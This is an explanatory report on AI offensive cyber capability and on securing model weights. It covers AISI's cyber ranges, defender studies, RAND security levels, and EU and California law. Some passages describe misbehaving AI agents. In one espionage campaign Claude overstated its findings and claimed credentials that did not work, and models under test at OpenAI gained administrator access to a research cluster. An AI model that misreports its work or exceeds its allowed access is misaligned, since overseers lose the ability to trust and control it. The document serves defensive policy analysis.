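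The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs some of the most informative independent tests of AI attackers. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent can attempt a complete intrusion. AISI estimates that the best known of these, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. An agent has to complete 32 steps across four subnets and about 20 hosts, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

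AISI reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. A few weeks later a newer version of the same model did twice as well. It also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, as described in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

Both of those networks contained deliberate weaknesses and had no active defenders. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the US security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed its design. The range represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separately managed Windows environments for the office, administration and research. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated security software on the machines. The target was administrator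 control of the research environment, and AISI planted no route to it.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy. AISI's 1 December announcement, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), reports that two did. The table's run counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

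| Simulated network | Reported | Model | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
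| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least 78% on this network, with 95% confidence. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 in model fees, and its fastest run cost about $50. At those prices, an attacker could afford to try hundreds of networks.

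Zero Energy provides good evidence about the inner defences but very little about the outer boundary. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), an error in the range's router let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the outer machines. They had no login credentials, but they effectively started from an assumed breach. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation and test models from both outside and inside.

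Another reason for caution is that nobody was watching the network or responding to alerts. AISI had also switched off the models' own safeguards against hacking, as well as a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, which didn't work well in the simulation. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. On the other hand, the range had no careless users, forgotten servers or old software, all of which help intruders in real companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports the NCSC's view that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

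GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones in mid-2026, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, but it never solved Zero Energy. Zero Energy's stronger controls and lack of planted weaknesses were together enough to stop one of the best attackers of that summer, though by December they no longer stopped the best.

These results also exceed what many specialists expected of AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack using estimates from cybersecurity experts and from language models acting as experts. Their risk models suggested that AI would help attackers most with getting in, running malicious code and causing damage, and less with the other eleven stages considered, including lateral movement. Murray and colleagues advised against basing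 decisions on their exact figures. Both Astra models have since got through the middle stages of an intrusion without help.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to have Chinese state backing had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for a few important decisions. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes overstated its findings or claimed to have credentials that didn't work. The low success rate is weak evidence about today's risk, because the models are now far more capable. It is also unclear how much the victims' defences contributed to the failures, since the agent made many mistakes.

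Anthropic could detect that campaign because the attackers were using its service. A developer can't monitor a model that attackers have downloaded and run on their own machines. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. The NCSC expects open models comparable to Astra to appear during 2027.

### Networks with active defenders

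Zero Energy does not show whether a team that was watching could have stopped the models. The most direct evidence is in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), which ran an AI attacker on the same simulated networks with and without an AI defender. The defender could strengthen the machines, look for intruders and respond to them during the attack.

In two scenarios, one with 6 hosts and one with 30, the attacker captured every target when nobody defended the network and none against the most effective arrangement of defenders. In a military intelligence scenario, the number of hosts it took over fell from 16 to zero. A simulated company was harder to defend, and the attacker took three times as long but still compromised about six of the 13 hosts, compared with 11 without a defender.

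These are large effects, but vendors ran the study. The lead researchers work for Alias Robotics, whose own model was one of the defenders, and the company that supplied the military and corporate scenarios also took part. The runs with 6 and 30 hosts lasted only an hour. An attacker who captures nothing in an hour might still succeed in 15 hours, the median length of a run on Zero Energy. The defenders also did several things at once, so the results don't separate the benefit of stronger settings from that of spotting the attacker.

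On the simulated company network, Alias Robotics' smaller model detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6, the other defender. But it didn't replace the stolen credentials, and it locked itself out of the system. The attacker took over 11 of the 13 hosts, the same number as with no defender. Human defenders can fail in much the same way if they cut off one compromised machine but leave the passwords from it working.

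AI defenders also need access rights, which are sometimes very broad. In one arrangement, a single agent had administrator rights on every machine. Those rights let it respond quickly, but an intruder who took over the agent would control the whole network. An AI developer that uses such a defender should treat it as part of the control plane, and could let it isolate machines without letting it read the model weights stored on them.

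Agents may also be easier to detect than their success rates suggest. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of simulated networks published in June, found that leading agents could complete some realistic attacks but often set off decoys and left warning signs when the network had defences. Their performance also varied from run to run, though the Astra results make that finding out of date for at least one network. A range without defenders can't show whether newer models are harder to detect. Until someone tests this, decoys near the weight store are a cheap precaution.

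### How quickly attackers move

A barrier that only delays an intruder is useful if defenders respond during the delay. The table shows the median and fastest times for GPT-6.2 Astra alongside three real or authorised intrusions covered earlier.

| Attacker | Distance covered | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected AI agent, in the case Sysdig recorded | Public notebook server to a database | Under 1 hour |
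| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | Network access to control of the research environment | 15.4 hours (fastest 5.3) |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | One worker to several clusters | Under 13 hours |
| CISA's human red team, published 2024 | Web server to a Windows domain controller | About 2 weeks |

The attackers had different targets and started from different positions, so the times in the table don't measure how much faster an AI agent is than a person. CISA's team was also trying to stay hidden, whereas the agents at Hugging Face took little care. The older GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours for the same task on Zero Energy, which suggests attack times can fall quickly from one model to the next.

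All three AI attacks fit easily into a weekend. The 62 hours from 6 pm on Friday to 8 am on Monday are enough for four consecutive runs of median length by GPT-6.2 Astra. Even if better barriers tripled the median time, as the AI defender did on the simulated company network, an attack would take 46 hours and could still finish before anyone returned to work. A developer therefore needs either staff who respond at night and at weekends or automated responses that it trusts to cut off a machine without human approval. Automated responses will sometimes interrupt an expensive training run by mistake. This risk is easier to accept if the response first blocks new connections to the weight store and leaves the running job alone.

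Attackers' speed also affects how long a company can wait to repair a known flaw. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to fix flaws in internet-connected systems within hours, not days.

### Do established controls still decide the outcome?

The NCSC is the clearest advocate of the view that these measures work. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, responded to the Zero Energy results in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine, he argued that the tools and standards to protect against AI-powered attacks already exist, and that only the urgency of applying them is new. The measures he lists are familiar: taking systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, installing updates, protecting administrators' accounts, watching for intruders and practising recovery.

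Most of the known intrusions support his view. Better use of ordinary controls would have stopped or at least slowed CISA's red teams, the intruder at Hugging Face, and the Anthropic models that broke into outside organisations during tests.

The opposing view is that an organisation can't apply ordinary controls perfectly, and that a patient agent will find whichever mistake remains. OpenAI now takes roughly this position on its research network, where it no longer considers any single control fully reliable. Zero Energy supports this view. The models found routes that the specialists who built the network hadn't put there, and the specialists also made a mistake in the router, despite months of work and an outside review.

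A rough calculation shows why a second layer could help so much. Suppose a network has 1,000 routes that its rules should block, and each rule has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one route is open is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. A human tester with a few weeks might miss an open route, but an agent that tries every route will find it. If a second set of rules covers the same routes and its errors are independent of the first set's, the chance that at least one route is open in both falls to about 0.1%.

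The benefit depends heavily on whether errors in the two layers are independent. If one error in ten comes from a shared source, such as a configuration system that writes both sets of rules, the chance of an open route rises to about 10%. Two layers would still be much better than one, but roughly a hundred times worse than if their errors were independent. An AI developer would therefore gain more from having different teams and systems manage the two layers than from adding a third layer to the same system.

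The two positions are closer than they sound, because Haigh's list includes monitoring and recovery, which are layers too. Nobody was monitoring Zero Energy, so its failure doesn't show that the full set of established controls would fail. Help Net Security reports that Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of UK company networks unaided. He also cautioned that the test is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

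The evidence suggests that most organisations should start with basic security measures, because attackers seldom need anything more sophisticated than a stolen password. It also supports protecting model weights with several independent layers, because a theft can't be undone and a determined attacker can try thousands of times. Those layers still depend on basic measures such as separate administrator logins.

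Very little of this evidence comes from AI clusters. The simulated networks represent ordinary companies, and Zero Energy runs on Windows with no cloud services. Only the intrusions at Hugging Face and OpenAI involved real AI infrastructure, and neither was an experiment that changed one control and kept the rest the same. Both intrusions depended on stolen credentials and shared services, so findings about those probably carry over. Findings about firewalls on individual machines may not carry over, because traffic on a cluster's fast links can bypass the firewalls.

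A useful experiment would be to build a small training cluster with shared storage, fast links and a decoy weight file, then run the same agent against it many times, with one control switched off in each set of runs. The median run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, 20 runs for each of ten controls would cost about $34,000 in model fees. The hardware and supervising staff would cost more, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

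## How strong must the protection be, and who requires it?

No network is secure against everyone, so a developer has to decide which attackers to stop. Defenses that stop a criminal gang may only delay a foreign intelligence service, which can bribe staff, tamper with equipment before delivery and wait for years. Most of the debate about how strong AI companies' security should be uses a scale that RAND published in 2024, which matches five classes of attacker with five security levels for model weights.

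### Five classes of attacker

RAND defines each class by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same definitions in their 2026 RAND study of secret research methods.

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist | One person, several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
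| 3 | Criminal syndicate, industrial spy or insider | Ten specialists, several months | $1 million | SL3 |
| 4 | State-backed group on a standard operation | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | SL4 |
| 5 | Leading state on a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | SL5 |

A dishonest employee has far less money than a criminal syndicate but starts with valid access. RAND puts both in the third class because defending against each costs about the same.

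To decide which defences belong at each level, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from unpatched software and stolen logins to bribery and armed break-ins. Experts rated how feasible each was for each class of attacker against an average technology company with basic security. RAND then placed each defence at the lowest level where the matching attacker could plausibly use the method it blocks. Eight of the 38 methods are probably feasible only for the two strongest classes, so a company that has only dealt with criminals may never have prepared for those methods.

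The ratings are rough averages of expert opinion. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed much more about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. RAND describes its lists as a starting point, not a standard that a company can certify itself against.

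A company that reaches SL4 would still face considerable risk, because the definition covers only "most" standard operations by states, and the leading states can each run more than 100 of these a year. If a company's defences stop 95% of such operations and one state tries ten times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The budgets in the table also look out of date. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest simulated company network for a median of $168 in model fees, so RAND's weakest attacker could pay for five such runs. Nobody was defending that network, but the result suggests that attackers with small budgets will soon have skills that RAND assigned to a higher class. RAND's deadlines for software updates look dated too. At SL3, a company has seven days to install critical updates on its production systems, whereas the NCSC now advises fixing flaws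 in internet-connected systems within hours. It therefore seems best to define each level by the attacker it should stop, treat it as a goal, and revise the list of measures as attackers improve.

### What each level involves

The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 also needs everything from SL1 to SL3. The table shows the main additions for the three defences.

| Level | Network isolation | Access to weights | Testing | Independent layers |
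|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Ordinary firewall | Relevant groups of staff, with a log of each access | Yearly review by the company's own staff | None specified |
| SL2 | Weights only on servers; sensitive work only from the internal network or a VPN | Relevant staff, using hardware security keys | Outside penetration test | None specified |
| SL3 | Dedicated machines in a few central locations | Restricted interfaces, temporary rights and approval by several people | Continuous penetration tests; elite outside red team | 2 |
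| SL4 | Physically separate systems with hardware limits on outgoing data | Simple interfaces built into special hardware | Repeated attempts to send weights out from inside; tests of physical security | 4 |
| SL5 | Completely isolated network, or weights sealed inside special hardware | Nobody works on the system alone | Permanent team looking for unknown flaws | 8 |

RAND counts a layer as independent only if it should hold after all the others have failed. Red teams should test each layer separately, and if one fails, the company should treat the whole system as having failed. This is more demanding than an ordinary red-team test, which a company can pass if its outer firewall stops the testers, even if nothing behind the firewall works.

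From SL3 upwards, even authorised researchers can't read the weight files directly. RAND suggests three alternatives: researchers can use an interface with a few approved functions, run any code in an environment that limits how much data comes out, or work without limits in a sealed room with no outside connections. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging models and studying their internal workings, satisfy none of these because they give full access to the weights. At most 20 people should be able to copy the weights.

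For the second alternative, RAND gives the example of a monthly output quota of 1 GB per researcher, with at most 50 accounts. The limit on accounts matters as much as the quota, because one dishonest researcher would need 83 years to remove a 1 TB model, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need only 20 months. RAND also advises assuming that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of the file's size, because a thief can compress the weights or take only some of them. The 50 accounts could then leak the useful part within two months.

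At SL4, RAND suggests that the data leaving a protected system each year should not exceed about 5% of the size of the weights. For a 1 TB model, that is 50 GB a year, or roughly 400 tokens a second at four bytes each. A public service producing a trillion tokens a day would need about 29,000 separate systems to stay within the limit, and the limit would hardly slow an intruder who controlled all of them. It helps against an intruder who controls a few, but it can't be the main protection for a popular product. RAND says the right threshold needs more research, and its experts argued heatedly over whether output limits work at all.

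Other SL4 measures are simpler. Any change to the code that handles weights must wait at least 24 hours between proposal and approval, so an intruder who takes over two employees' laptops can't propose and approve a malicious change overnight. It would be sensible to count only working days, since much of the attack on Hugging Face took place over a weekend. Software inside the protected system also continually tries to copy itself to the internet, to check that the isolation still holds.

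SL4 also requires a larger and more powerful security team. RAND recommends a team of about 100 people, at least ten of them with direct experience of state-level attackers, with the power to veto product and network decisions. A large developer can afford the salaries, but may find it much harder to let this team stop a profitable product.

### Work towards SL5

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. It expected training and some research to move to completely isolated networks, from which no more than 50 GB of data could leave each month, after review by several people. Models that serve users would run inside sealed devices that can answer requests and perform limited fine-tuning but can't output the weights. Banks and certificate authorities use similar devices to protect encryption keys, which are tiny. Building a device that holds terabytes of weights and works with thousands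 of others is much harder, and RAND knew of no working example.

The preliminary draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues sets more detailed requirements for meeting the goal, including the Weight Enclaves and shielded rooms described earlier. It relies more on isolating whole rooms and networks than on a new kind of device, so a company could start implementing parts of it sooner. But a model inside such a network can't easily serve the public, so a developer might use SL5 facilities for its most capable unreleased models and accept weaker protection for the models it sells.

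This would be a compromise, because a released model can be nearly as capable as the one still in the laboratory. It would work best if the company kept the most dangerous models in the isolated facility until it could protect them elsewhere, which would delay their release.

### Protecting research methods

A thief who learns how a company trains its models can use the method on every later model, whereas copying the weights yields only one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But a stolen method is valuable only to someone with enough computers, data and skilled staff to use it.

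The study lists 44 ways to steal research methods, six of which were not in RAND's earlier work. These six include getting information from former employees, drawing it out of current ones in conversation and looking over someone's shoulder at a screen. The study bases its five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) on the security levels for model weights and on the views of 20 experts.

| Level | How the company divides its knowledge | Examples of other measures |
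|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No new divisions | Private internal copies of AI models for testing |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it | Security training; formal exit procedures |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments, enforced by the login system | No personal devices for research; screening of new staff |
| ISL4 | Encryption separates the compartments | Strict rules on foreign travel; mandatory holidays, during which others may notice irregularities |
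| ISL5 | Nobody works in two of the top compartments | No remote work; living quarters on site |

A company can choose different levels for its weights and its methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of SL4 for weights and ISL2 for methods. This seems reasonable for many developers, since compartments slow research more than limits on weight files do.

AI coding assistants make compartments harder to maintain. An assistant that can read the whole code base may reveal one team's methods to another. ISL4 also rules out assistants that run outside the company's own systems. An AI developer could run its own model separately in each compartment, but each copy would also need protection.

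### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter, and Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* adds that Reuters could not verify it. The accounts don't name the assessors or the missing measures, so "slightly below" could mean a few late software updates or a serious gap in protection against insiders.

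Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, supports the rating on the record. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes her saying the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3".

The companies' own disclosures make the rating plausible. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its weight protections were not meant to withstand sophisticated insiders, whereas SL3 covers insiders as senior as a leading researcher. According to Free Press Journal, the company's August report again admitted its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders, and also against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. Anthropic said it was investing in stronger protection and that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. Anthropic's *Risk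 Report* (2026) also lists weight security among the controls meant to block harmful actions by the company's own models, so the gap may affect more than theft by outsiders.

The best public evidence about OpenAI's protection is the July 2026 incident, in which models under test gained administrator access to a cloud cluster in its research network. OpenAI has not reported that the models reached any weights, but it would be surprising for them to gain that access in a network with two independent layers of protection. OpenAI has been redesigning the network since the incident.

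OpenAI had tightened its security before then. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced AI models* describes steps the Financial Times reported in 2025, including biometric entry controls and a rule that internal systems stay offline unless someone approves internet access. Staff could discuss a secret project only with colleagues cleared for it. Some of these steps resemble ISL4 measures, but a list of impressive controls is weak evidence of a company's level because one missing basic control can leave an easier way in.

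According to ProtoThema, OpenAI responded to the Financial Times report by calling model security one of its main priorities and saying it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats needed more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter on which industry and government must cooperate. Neither company disputed the rating in the replies ProtoThema reported.

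Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (Amodei, 2026). Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. A spokesperson told the newspaper that Anthropic had also moved dozens of employees to security work and strictly limited the use of computers for development, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*.

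Delaying pretraining clearly helps security, because nobody can steal weights that don't exist yet. Six weeks is also long enough to remove unnecessary access rights, separate some shared services and repeat the attacks that worked in earlier tests. It is far too short to build shielded facilities or develop new chips, so the delay might help Anthropic complete SL3 but can't get it to SL5.

### Binding law

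The most direct legal duty comes from Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026.

The Act doesn't define "adequate". Companies can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) and use it to demonstrate compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. A signatory must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders and outside attackers other than states, and choose measures that meet this goal. The Code recommends measures for network access, for the people and software that can reach unreleased weights, and for independent security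 reviews and red teaming, but a signatory may use others that achieve the same objectives.

The Code's minimum is therefore close to SL3, since it lists much the same attackers. The minimum also covers any other attackers the company should expect, and a leading developer would struggle to argue that these don't include foreign intelligence services. If the reported ratings are right, the Commission could reasonably ask both companies how they meet the minimum, particularly on protection against insiders. But the Code doesn't require SL4 or any other numbered level, and a signatory helps define the goal the regulator judges it against.

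The Act also requires adversarial testing, but of the model's behaviour. A company could comply by checking whether a model helps users build weapons, without testing whether an intruder could reach the weights. Among these European rules, only the Code specifically covers red teams that attack the company's own systems.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. It applies to developers that train very large models, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law sets no minimum for segmentation or access control, so a company with modest security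 can comply by describing it accurately.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the theft of weights counts only if it causes death or injury. A spy who copied a model and used it secretly might never cause a reportable incident. This is a serious gap, because other developers could use details of the theft to protect themselves. A duty to report any confirmed theft confidentially would be a small burden on companies and would give governments better evidence of how often weights are stolen.

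### Official advice

Guidance from security agencies is more specific than these laws but mostly voluntary. The *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), from the NCSC, CISA and agencies in other countries, recommend access controls for models, data and the pipelines that process them, in research as well as in products. They also recommend separating environments that hold sensitive code or data, and releasing a system only after a security evaluation such as red teaming.

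*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the NSA published with CISA, the NCSC and others, is mainly for organisations that run models built by someone else. It recommends strictly isolating weight storage, for example in a separate enclave or a hardware security device, and bringing in outside experts for audits and penetration tests. These measures are close to what RAND asks for at SL3 and in parts of SL4. The guidance doesn't set a deadline or name the class of attacker the measures should stop.

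NIST's controls for computing clusters are also advice, but some of its other publications become binding through contracts. RAND includes one of them in SL3: SP 800-171, which sets out how US government contractors should protect sensitive but unclassified information. At SL4, RAND adds the controls that the US government applies to cloud services handling its most sensitive unclassified data. An AI developer that wants government customers may therefore have to adopt part of RAND's list. But the contract would protect the government's data and might not cover a separate network where the developer trains its models.

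A developer that followed all of this advice would have fairly good protection against criminals. Officials worry most about foreign states, but the public guidance covers them much less, and information about their methods is often classified.

### How far should a developer go?

The argument for defending against states is that the most capable models are now useful to intelligence services. In early December 2026, the NSA warned that discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption. According to Free Press Journal, US officials had revealed that both OpenAI and Anthropic had software that could break certain encryption standards, although the officials said the risk was not immediate or widespread. A state that stole the models used for this work might be able to repeat it.

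Better security would also make it less risky to slow down AI development. Amodei wants developers to build AI at a safer pace but rejects a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead. If such a state can steal the newest weights, someone else may already be using a model without safety precautions while the company delays it to add them.

The main objection is the burden on companies. Rosen says they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict employees' access to sensitive information, all of which could slow research. In the 2026 RAND study, experts who stressed the need for strong security and those who stressed its expense mostly accepted each other's point, but they disagreed about whether the benefits justified the cost for a particular organisation. The experts' backgrounds seemed to affect their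 views on physical measures such as soundproof rooms and shielding against radio emissions. Most of those from intelligence agencies considered these measures essential against states, while some from commercial cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

Stolen weights also lose value as other models improve. If freely downloadable models are only about half a year behind the best closed ones, as AISI found for hacking in July 2026, a thief gains a few months' lead. Permanent restrictions on thousands of employees are a heavy burden to impose to prevent that. But a few months could matter a great deal if a model can find flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and stolen research methods may stay valuable for longer. This argument supports SL5 for a small number of unusually dangerous models more than for everything a company makes.

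A company may be unable to reach SL5 alone, even if it is willing to pay. It can't check job applicants against intelligence files or read classified reports on which suppliers a foreign state has compromised. RAND expects SL5 to require help from the national security community, and Rosen also wants the government to share threat assessments and expertise. Government help doesn't guarantee security, since RAND's examples of serious breaches include some at several US intelligence agencies. Close involvement would also give the government more influence over which researchers a company hires and what it builds.

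Much of the work doesn't depend on government help. RAND generally advises completing one level before starting the next, but if a company needs to move up several levels within a few years, it should begin the slowest tasks early. For OpenAI and Anthropic, this probably means completing SL3 now while they design isolated facilities and order suitable hardware. Waiting for a government programme before doing either could delay them by years.

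Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Amodei has proposed that AI legislation include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and independent evaluators working inside companies. ProtoThema reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, also wants outside evaluators to have access to internal systems so they can assess both what the models can do and how well safeguards work. These general proposals wouldn't necessarily require a red-team attack on the systems that protect model weights, but a law could define testing to include one.

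European banks already have to undergo such attacks, so the idea is practical. A version for AI developers could follow RAND's rule and test each layer separately, starting from an assumed breach and using a decoy in place of real weights. The regulator could choose or approve an outside team, because testers who depend on the company for their next contract would be less free to report failures. The detailed results would have to stay secret, because an attacker could use them to decide where to start, but the regulator could publish which class of attacker the defences withstood.

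Such tests would be expensive, and there may not be enough qualified people to test every developer often. It would make sense to start with the few companies whose models could do the most damage if stolen, and to repeat a test after major changes to the network. A legal duty would also remove one commercial reason for delay. A developer that pauses research to improve its security may fall behind competitors that don't, but a common rule would require them all to spend the time.
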